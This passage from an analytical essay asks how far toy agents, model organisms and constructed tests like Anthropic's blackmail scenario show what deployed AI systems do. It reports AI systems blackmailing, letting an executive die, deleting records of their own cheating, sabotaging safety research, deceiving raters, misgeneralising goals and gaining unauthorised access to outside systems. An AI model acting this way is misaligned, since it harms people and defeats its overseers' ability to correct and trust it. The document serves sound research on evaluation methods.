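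He argues that cities would still be segregated if nobody had such mild preferences. Some surveys find that many people want to live where their own group is in a large majority, and other research points to discrimination in housing. But asking whether segregation would exist without mild preferences can give the wrong answer about whether they explain it when there is more than one sufficient cause. If two fires start in a barn at once and either would have burned it down, the barn would have burned without one of them, but that fire may still have played a part. Verreault-Julien mentions that segregation may have several sufficient causes, and at one point says only that we cannot establish that mild preferences explain it. The evidence supports this more cautious conclusion better than the claim that they do not explain it.

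This does not affect Grüne-Yanoff's argument, which needs only a possible cause. It matters more whether mild preferences really have the disposition. Verreault-Julien says it is widely accepted that they do, and that the model's result survives many changes in its assumptions. Both are some reason to believe it, but neither shows whether real people could act on their preferences as the tokens do. Verreault-Julien adds that even if mild preferences do not have the disposition, it might be possible for them to have it, but we would need a reason to believe that too.

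### Which proposals keep learning without resemblance?

The proposals differ in what they require of the relation between a model and the world, and in what they allow people to conclude.

| Proposal | Required relation to the world | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sjölin Wirling | Similarity in the respects that matter | What could happen to a particular target |
| Nappo | Some similarity, though not in causes | Whether a hypothesis about a target deserves more or less confidence |
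| Casini | Weak similarity, with plausible assumptions and robust results | What actually explains a phenomenon |
| Nguyen | Accurate representation, without appropriate similarity | What a target tends to do, and perhaps why |
| Verreault-Julien | Accurate representation of a disposition, in the case of the checkerboard | What could explain a phenomenon |
| Reutlinger and colleagues | No accurate representation of actual causes | What could explain a phenomenon |

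Sjölin Wirling, Nappo and Casini all abandon the idea of learning without resemblance, at least for the models they discuss. Nguyen keeps the idea but replaces resemblance with a weaker form of representation, in which a model can accurately represent a tendency without resembling the thing that has it. Verreault-Julien also relies on accurate representation. Only Reutlinger and colleagues allow for learning from a model that accurately represents no actual cause, and they limit what can be learned to possible explanations.

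None of them shows that a model can justify *S* by itself, so *No Learning from Minimal Models* is right that people need further information about the world. But this information may concern only the parts, as with the bridge of a new design. Credibility can therefore be evidence of possibility if it reflects experience of those parts. Most people have some idea of why families move house, so they have some basis for judging whether people could follow Schelling's rule. Hardly anyone has comparable experience of traders who each revise a hundred forecasting rules at a fixed speed, so finding that simulation credible is a much weaker reason to think such a market could exist, even if the simulation is internally consistent.

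## Do toy agents that misbehave count as minimal models or as real cases?

A trained AI agent is a real AI agent, however simple its world. If somebody believes that no trained agent can behave in a certain way, a toy agent that behaves that way refutes the belief, and nobody has to judge whether an imaginary scenario is possible. For beliefs about other systems, such as the assistants people use every day, the same agent is only a model, and we need further assumptions to learn about those systems from it.

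### Machines that refute a belief by existing

Schlimm (2008), in *Learning from the existence of models*, takes his examples from the history of psychology. In the early twentieth century, many scientists thought that a purely mechanical device could not produce behaviour involving a mind. The psychologist Clark Hull answered them with an electric circuit that had two switches and a light bulb. At first, only one switch lit the bulb. Turning on both together charged a cell that the other switch could later discharge through the bulb, so after enough repetitions that switch lit the bulb by itself, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at the sound of a bell.

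Another common assumption was that a brain's performance depends mainly on how many cells it has. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built wheeled robots he called tortoises. Each had only two functional units, each simulating one brain cell. The robots found their way around obstacles to a light, and people who saw them were astonished to learn how simple the machines were inside.

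The logic is the same as before, except that we don't need credibility to support *S*, the claim that the case is possible, because whatever exists is possible.

People can still dispute whether the machine has the ability in question. Hull's circuit imitates a conditioned reflex, but learning may involve more than that. Hull expected his opponents to respond to each new machine by retreating to abilities that no machine had yet shown. Schlimm also warns against concluding from the tortoises that a few components are always enough for complex behaviour, or that animals manage with so few.

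Grüne-Yanoff noted in 2009 that these cases are special because the beliefs were about what people can build, and he concluded that they do not generalise. He is right about economics, but many beliefs in AI safety are about what people can build or train, so such cases are common there.

### A theorem, a small agent and a large model

Researchers support claims about misbehaving AI with at least three kinds of thing, and these refute different beliefs.

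| What researchers have | Belief it refutes directly | Belief it reaches only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about idealised agents | No agent that fits the definition would behave this way | No real system could behave this way |
| A small agent trained in a toy environment | No trained agent behaves this way | No large language model could behave this way |
| A large model deliberately trained to misbehave | Nobody can make such a model behave this way | Such a model never behaves this way unless its developers intend it |

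An invented example shows the kind of result a theorem can prove. Suppose an ideal agent always brings about the outcome it values most. Letting people switch it off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, so that each is equally likely to be the best, the agent stays on with probability 3/4, although nobody has rewarded it for staying on. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, the probability is 99/100. Alexander Turner and colleagues published much more general theorems about power-seeking in 2021.

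The example contradicts the belief that an agent will avoid being switched off only if somebody has given it a wish to survive. But it does so only for ideal agents. Schlimm mentions a similar case in mathematics. Beltrami and Klein's models of non-Euclidean geometry established that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other axioms, but they did not show that physical space is non-Euclidean. Similarly, to conclude that a real system could avoid being switched off for this reason, we have to assume that it could choose well enough among many outcomes and could have goals of the right kind. The theorem is therefore in the same position as Akerlof's proof.

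A "model organism" is a large model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The name comes from the animals that biologists study to learn about humans. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used 108 model organisms to test whether consistency training is harmless. This training makes a model agree with itself across different samples or wordings of a question. Some of the organisms had learned from examples in which a user gave the correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the model confirmed it. They then flattered users by confirming wrong answers too. Each of the seven consistency training methods made this flattery worse more often than better.

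This directly refutes the belief that consistency training never makes a model's behaviour worse. Africa and Mani left out the runs in which they had failed to make a model misbehave. The refutation still holds, because it needs only one case, but we can't tell from their sample how easily models acquire such faults.

Whether a trained system is a minimal model depends on what it is used to model. Any trained system is a real case of a trained system, so it is not a minimal model of trained systems in general. A small game-playing agent may be a minimal model of a commercial assistant, because nobody has established a relevant similarity between the two. A copy of that assistant with a little extra training is much too similar to the original to be a minimal model of it.

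### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced counterexamples to the belief that an agent ends up with the wrong goal only if its designers rewarded the wrong thing. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game. It starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

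The reward was exactly what the designers intended, but on the training levels the agent could earn it equally well by learning to go to the coin or to go to the right. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a different goal.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them by accident, so its score can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

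A defender of the original belief could retreat to a narrower one. Perhaps a wrong goal requires either a wrong reward or training in which the right and wrong goals always earn the same. The CoinRun agent does not refute this, but two other agents in the Langosco experiments count against it:

- **The maze:** A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agents went on using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer always the right place to go.
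- **Keys and chests:** An agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Collecting keys had never earned anything by itself.

### Did the agent really have a wrong goal?

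As with Hull's circuit, one can ask whether the CoinRun agent has the property that matters, in this case a wrong goal. An agent that misses the coin because it is clumsy does not have one, and a simple agent may have no goal at all.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent pursuing a goal or by it being a "device" that follows a rule without pursuing anything. They calculated how probable each explanation makes the path in a small grid world. The probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was above 99.9 per cent for one that went to where its goal used to be, and about 7 per cent for one that had only memorised a series of moves and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

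For CoinRun itself, the researchers used a simpler test to find out whether the agent had learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end, where the coin had always been. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Even in an agent this small, two parts had learned different things, so it is not obvious what "the agent's goal" refers to.

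If an agent's goal is whatever its behaviour reliably aims at, the CoinRun agent refutes the belief that a wrong goal requires a wrong reward. Someone who thinks having a goal also requires planning can keep that belief, since Langosco and colleagues do not claim their agents plan.

There is little evidence that specialists held the belief. Researchers had been discussing related concerns in public since at least 2016, and others had suggested both the maze and the keys-and-chests experiments before Langosco and colleagues carried them out. Many of those interested in the question presumably expected a result like this. The experiments gave them an actual case, where before they had only arguments that one was possible, and a set-up in which they could look for remedies.

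Later work has mostly used the experiment in that way. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the CoinRun result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found that results improved greatly when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the 2023 experiment, the agent kept learning without any reward on levels with the coin elsewhere, and reportedly went back for coins it had missed. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tried feedback from a language model as a remedy.

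### Bad code and bad advice

A more recent case, emergent misalignment, involves large language models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI came across it. They took GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, and gave it a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

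The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested poisoning a husband. It gave such answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions that had nothing to do with code, and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect is stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model, for which *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 per cent.

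In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the director of Truthful AI describes two comparisons that help identify the cause of the misalignment. When the team trained the model on similar answers without the security flaws, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the answers contained the flaws but the user had asked for them, for example to use in a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and it also mattered that the model was giving it to somebody who had not asked for the flaws and might not notice them.

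These models directly refute the belief that a language model will misbehave broadly only if its fine-tuning data are broadly bad. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it with other narrow data. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o recommended robbing a bank to somebody who needed money. They found the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the misbehavior was not just a loss of earlier training to refuse harmful requests.

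### Was anybody surprised?

Neither Grüne-Yanoff nor Schelling named anyone who held the belief that the checkerboard refuted. Betley and colleagues did better by surveying other researchers before publishing. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on their paper, quotes Evans's explanation that researchers who did not know the results received a long list of possible outcomes, with the real ones included among other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real outcomes highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

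This is good evidence, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they knew something all along. Several people said online that the result was obvious, and Evans answered one of them by pointing to the survey. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted that he "wouldn't have called this outcome". Betley and colleagues came across the result while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They became suspicious when the model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Betley attributes the discovery largely to luck.

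The survey has limits. Evans called it "a little survey" in the interview, and a person can find an outcome very surprising without thinking it impossible. The researchers may never have considered the question before they saw the list. Still, people can learn a great deal from a real case without having held a firm impossibility hypothesis. Suppose a researcher had been 0.95 confident that narrow fine-tuning could not cause broad misbehaviour. In the earlier calculation, someone who began with that much confidence in an impossibility hypothesis and was 0.6 confident in a model's assumptions remained 0.88 confident in the hypothesis. In a real case, the researcher can't keep the hypothesis by deciding that the scenario is impossible, because it has happened. If they are 0.99 confident that the experiment shows what it seems to, their confidence in the hypothesis can be at most 0.01.

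Surprise is also better evidence about researchers than about models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the effect is really "emergent" relative to the original model, or whether we could have expected it from the similarity between that model's internal representations of the data.

### Bad data at which stage?

The belief about training data could concern fine-tuning alone or all of training. The fine-tuning data were narrow, but GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which presumably included many villains. Someone could therefore accept the result and still believe that broad misbehaviour requires broadly bad data at *some* stage of training.

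Research on the cause gives this broader belief some support. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that models acquire such features when they first learn from large amounts of text. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing a similar set of features from a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

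In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible for emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning models on these stories did not reliably make them misbehave, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did. So the form of the data seems to matter as well as the content.

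To refute the broader belief directly, researchers would need to train a model from scratch on text without villains, fine-tune it on insecure code and see whether it still became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning a model already trained on text about villains cannot settle the question.

### Is the misbehaviour real?

As with the CoinRun agent, a critic can accept that the model exists but doubt that it has the claimed property. Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, and the results depend on how they set up that judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in different ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

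They also fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on two harmless but unusual datasets, one expressing unpopular tastes in art and design and the other about excrement. The judge still classified 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of the coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. If those answers really are misaligned, they refute even the weaker belief that broad misbehaviour requires at least *some* morally bad data in fine-tuning. If the judge misclassified them, low rates in other experiments may be mistakes too. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that every model with a rate of 5 per cent has learned to be malicious from bad data.

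*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work implied. A difference in length between the good and bad examples largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers corrected for this, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar overall rates of misbehavior can misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage gives little information about what has changed.

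These are serious problems for measuring the effect or explaining what causes it. They do much less to defend the belief that narrow data cannot cause broad misbehaviour, because even a brittle effect shows that it can. Even *An Emergent Mirage* reports that narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned. Wang and colleagues counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical actions, checked samples of them by hand, and found no such effect after fine-tuning on correct answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested.

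Betley and colleagues deliberately chose flawed code, so beliefs about ordinary training need separate evidence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes a more realistic experiment at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training close to the company's normal process. It then misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. The Anthropic case is enough to show that learning to cheat can lead to broader misbehaviour, though the second result shows that it doesn't always. How far such results should change anyone's view of deployed systems is a separate question.

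### Looking for one plausible failure

Some researchers deliberately use the same logic before anybody has built anything. In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a method for training safe AI and thinking of a plausible story in which it leads to "egregious" misalignment, where an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the method and look for a better one.

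Christiano considers a method in which people watch videos of the predicted results of an AI's plans and rate how good those results look. The AI then carries out the plan with the best predicted rating. In his story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it finds a plan that gains control of the cameras undetected. It then shows the raters a pleasant fiction, which looks better than anything it could really achieve. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but he sees nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

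That is an epistemic possibility, which is too weak to refute the belief that the method is safe. But Christiano wants a method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment, and one such story is enough to show that a method does not meet this standard. He compares this to theoretical computer science, where people look for solutions that work even in the worst case.

The standard is useful only if "plausible" excludes something, and Christiano gives an example in which it does. In one of his stories, an AI predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail. He realised this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. A more modest version, in which the AI simulates only some things in such detail, remained plausible. Filling in the details checks whether a story is coherent, much as writing a program does for a modeller.

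Christiano also considers the objection that his stories feature AI systems much simpler than anyone would build. He replies that a method that fails for simple systems is unlikely to work for complicated ones, since he knows of no method that needs complexity to succeed. This is a reason to take the stories seriously, but it is an assumption about real systems that the stories do not support.

He can't prove a method safe by failing to find a story of failure for it, because somebody may think of one later. At best, he expects to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He would then want to build the system and test it, since experiments may reveal failures that nobody imagined, as they did with emergent misalignment.

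## How far should toy demonstrations shift confidence about deployed AI systems?

A single demonstration can refute the belief that AI systems never misbehave in a certain way, or that they do so only under a certain condition. It is much weaker evidence about how often deployed systems misbehave. To judge that frequency, we need to know how hard researchers searched for the demonstration and how often similar circumstances arise in ordinary use.

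### Whether it can happen and how often it does

Suppose an AI agent that handles email for a fictional company threatens to expose an employee's secret. People might conclude any of the following:

- An AI agent can threaten somebody.
- An AI agent can threaten somebody without anyone telling it to.
- The agents that real companies use are likely to threaten people.

One case is enough to show that an agent can make threats, because the trained agent is real even if the company is imaginary. The case also shows that an agent can do this without instructions, as long as the researchers gave none, which readers can check in the prompt. But it is weak support for the conclusion about real companies, because the researchers chose the circumstances.

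If threats occur only in a certain kind of situation, their frequency is the product of two probabilities:

P(threat) = P(situation) × P(threat, given the situation)

A test measures at best the probability that an agent makes a threat once the situation arises. If that probability is 0.9 and the situation arises once in ten million tasks, agents will make about nine threats in 100 million tasks. Training that halves the probability will prevent four or five of them. If the situation instead arises once in 10,000 tasks, agents will make about 9,000 threats over the same 100 million tasks.

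Fumagalli's demand for information about the target is hard to avoid here. An experiment in an invented office cannot show how often an agent in a real one comes across a damaging secret just before being shut down.

### How much does searching weaken the evidence?

Researchers who want to demonstrate misbehaviour may try many set-ups before one works. This does not matter if they only want to show that the misbehaviour is possible, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often it happens.

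Suppose a team tries 1,000 set-ups independently, and each has the same probability *p* of producing misbehaviour. The probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

| Rate of misbehaviour | Success in a single attempt | At least one success in 1,000 | Exactly one success in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | over 0.9999 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

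If the team had tried only one set-up and it had worked, this would favour a success rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000 by a factor of ten. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should then be 91% confident in the higher one. But if we know only that at least one of 1,000 set-ups worked, the factor is 1/0.63, or about 1.6, and confidence in the higher rate should rise only to 61%.

If the team also reports that the other 999 set-ups failed, the evidence strongly favours the lower rate, because exactly one success is over 800 times more likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 than at 1 in 100. If we don't know about the failures, the same success can slightly favour the higher rate.

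A success after a long search is still evidence against extremely low success rates. At least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 600 times more likely if the rate is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in a million. However, these are rates among the set-ups the team tried, which may be very different from the situations that agents meet in practice.

Real searches are also rarely independent, because people learn from their failures. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes a competition in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, offered up to $1,000 for reproducible examples of AI agents misbehaving. It received 295 entries in five weeks and gave prizes to nine. In the winning entry, an agent had to work out every move of a puzzle itself, but it wrote a program to generate the 255 moves. When the game detected the cheating and invalidated the puzzle, the agent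 tried to delete the file that recorded this.

Nine out of 295, about 3 per cent, is not an estimate of how often agents misbehave, because contributors could refine an entry until it met the criteria, and nobody counted the drafts they discarded. The criteria also included novelty and "viral potential", so common but dull misbehaviour had little chance of winning. Turtayev and colleagues distinguish this deliberate testing from finding unprompted misbehaviour in the wild.

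### The blackmail test

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" is one of the best-known constructed tests. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in simulated scenarios. The models sometimes blackmailed people or helped with corporate espionage when they could not otherwise reach their goals.

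In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe the blackmail scenario, which they later reused. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails in its inbox that an executive called Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair. In some versions the model also has a goal that the shutdown would frustrate, such as serving American interests.

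Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Most of the models cancelled the alert when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

Anthropic acknowledged that the setup was artificial. It had deliberately limited the models' options and forced them to choose between failure and harm. It noted that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, such as raising concerns with users or finding another way forward. It called the emergency alert scenario "extremely contrived".

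The researchers also argued that such consistent results across developers pointed to a fundamental risk from agents based on large language models, not a quirk of one company's approach. This consistency is a good reason to think the behaviour did not depend on one company's training. But all 16 models were tested in the same few stories, and testing another model in them would have added almost nothing to what we know about how often such situations arise.

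### Which conditions does blackmail require?

A model can resort to blackmail in this scenario without being given a goal to protect. When Sutradhar and Roger reran the scenario in 2026, their default version gave the model no goal, and Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, still resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs.

Some goals can still make blackmail more common. The researchers tried four goals on a version of the model they had trained further for other purposes. Telling it to put practical results above ethical concerns raised blackmail from 11 of 60 runs to 23 of 60. The other three goals, which concerned fast AI deployment, safe AI development and continuity of service to clients, did not raise it. Refuting the claim that a condition is necessary therefore does not show that it is unimportant.

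Rates also vary enormously between models. The smaller Qwen3-8B was flagged for blackmail in 1 of 400 runs. That one run is enough to refute the belief that this model never blackmails, but only if it really was blackmail. Another language model classified the transcripts, and if it wrongly flagged 1 in 200 harmless ones, we would expect about two false alarms in 400 runs. Someone therefore needs to read the flagged transcript to check it.

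### What does a score of zero show?

The original rates are out of date for Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning it never blackmails anyone there. But we can't infer from this that the newer models behave well elsewhere, or from the earlier rate of 96 per cent that the older ones would routinely blackmail their users.

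Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show that a model's test score can improve without its general behaviour improving much. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the examples also included reasoning about ethics. But training on such similar cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

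A model trained on a different set of examples, in which the assistant advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, did as well on the three tests with much less training data. It also had the best results on a broader assessment. A good score is more informative when the training material does not resemble the test, because the model cannot have learned only how to handle that kind of test.

In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acts the way AIs typically act in such stories. If so, the rate of misbehaviour in a real office may depend on how much the office resembles such a story. They also warn that a score of 0 per cent on the current tests does not guarantee safety in every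 situation.

### Lessons from teaching apes to sign

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues criticise the blackmail test and similar experiments on "scheming", where an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But researchers had not worked out how often apes would produce such combinations by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and analysed another chimpanzee, Nim, signing, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

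Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a model's capability for scheming from its propensity, meaning its tendency to scheme without being instructed to. They argue that the blackmail test shows that models *can* behave unethically, but reveals relatively little about their propensity to do so or about how common this would be in the real world. We do not know whether the same models would have used blackmail in a less contrived story. This criticism is right and largely consistent with Anthropic's own caveats.

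Critics also object to how researchers interpret such behaviour. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and sometimes recommends the better one. Nobody would find this frightening. Some shutdown experiments also give a model two conflicting instructions, to finish its work and to let somebody turn it off, and the model sometimes follows the wrong one. If models follow conflicting instructions inconsistently whatever the subject, these experiments are not evidence that models want to survive.

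The dessert comparison casts doubt on an explanation of the behaviour, but not on the fact that it occurred. An engineer who cannot turn off an agent has a problem whether the agent is protecting itself or just confused about its instructions. But somebody who believes no current model has a drive to survive can accept the experiment's result and keep that belief.

### Three kinds of evidence

Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction more systematically. They want researchers to state which of three kinds of evidence they have for a claim about misbehaviour. The table applies their scheme to blackmail.

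| Kind of evidence | What it would establish about blackmail | What it can help to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model sends blackmail emails at a certain rate in a particular scenario | Monitoring and further research |
| Functional | In plausible conditions of use, and across different wordings and users, this reliably causes harm | Restrictions on deployment, or regulation |
| Causal | A particular factor, such as the threat of shutdown, produces the behaviour | Detailed arguments that a system is safe enough for high-stakes use |

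Researchers can have one kind of evidence without the others. For example, they might show what causes a behaviour without showing that the behaviour does harm outside the laboratory.

The kind of evidence researchers need depends on the belief they want to refute. Behavioural evidence is enough to refute the belief that no model will send a threat unless told to. Researchers need causal evidence to refute the belief that no model acts to preserve itself, since a model might resist shutdown for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task.

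In their checklist, they also ask researchers to report the base rate of misbehaviour, which is often low, and to discuss whether a few positive results among many negative ones are statistically significant. As the calculation above shows, knowing about 999 failures makes a great difference. They recommend testing harmless cases that resemble the misbehaviour as well, to see how often the measurement gives a false alarm.

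But a base rate depends on which cases are counted. Even if researchers published every run of the blackmail test, we would know only how often models resort to blackmail in that scenario. To estimate the rate in deployment, researchers would have to sample situations in roughly the proportions in which deployed agents encounter them.

### Is it worth showing only that something can happen?

Some researchers claim only that their demonstrations show a behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues quote a paper about a simulated stock trader that acted on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers who ran the simulation wrote that they did not aim to draw conclusions about how likely this was in practice, and called their example "an existence proof".

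An existence proof can be valuable by itself. Suppose a company lets an agent send emails unsupervised because the managers are certain that it would never threaten anyone unless instructed to. After seeing the blackmail test, they can no longer rely on that certainty. They may still decide that the risk is small, but they need evidence for this or must start checking the emails.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to possible dangers. But they argue that we cannot tell how great a risk is without knowing how likely the behaviour is and whether other people can reproduce it. If a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out once, we can't tell whether the player was cheating or made a mistake.

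That is a good argument about motives and tendencies. But one wrong call refutes the belief that the player's calls are always right, and a tournament that relied on this belief would have reason to appoint a line judge. The argument is also weaker against the blackmail test than against a single striking transcript, because several models resorted to blackmail in most of their runs.

Gupta and colleagues consider the objection that possible catastrophes may call for action on preliminary evidence. They acknowledge that people have used demands for more evidence to delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that people may reasonably act on uncertain evidence but should not describe it as settled. On this view, a demonstration can justify monitoring agents before anyone knows how often they misbehave.

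Even very rare misbehaviour can matter if enough people use a system. Suppose an agent has a one in a million chance of doing something seriously harmful on each task, independently of the others. Over ten million tasks, it is almost certain to do so at least once. If the chance is one in a trillion, the probability over the same number of tasks is only about 1 in 100,000. A company that could not tolerate even one such case would need to know which rate is closer to the truth, but a contrived demonstration is compatible with both.

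### Real incidents

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had done real damage or broken out of test environments. Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured it, so the models were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's earlier disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

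These incidents refute the belief that a leading company's model would never attack a real organisation without anyone intending it to. We would learn nothing more about that belief from a toy agent that attacked the wrong computer in a simulated network.

However, the incidents do not refute every similar belief. The models had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks, and they lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Someone can therefore accept the reports and still believe that a model will attack an outside organisation only if it is already taking part in a hacking exercise.

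Evidence also comes from ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) examined more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that they considered related to scheming. In some, the systems ignored direct instructions, got round safeguards or lied to users. Several of these behaviours had previously appeared only in reports of experiments.

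But the researchers found the posts by searching for particular words, and people are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so 698 out of 183,000, or about 0.4 per cent, is not the rate of misbehaviour among users. Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is less likely to explain the whole increase. However, people may also have been using agents more, or giving them more to do.

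The rate of incidents Anthropic found depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After identifying a fourth incident, it searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. That brings the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The lower rate is not reassuring, because most of those 481 million transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, and neither rate measures how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

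### What can simulations add once the real thing has happened?

A real incident happens in one set of circumstances, but researchers can vary those circumstances in a simulation to find out which were necessary.

Anthropic did this by restarting models partway through the records of the incidents, with some of the evidence altered. Stronger evidence that the target was a real organisation did not meaningfully change how often Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack, unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 continued the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. These findings are useful for preventing another incident, and the researchers could not have learned them from the original records alone.

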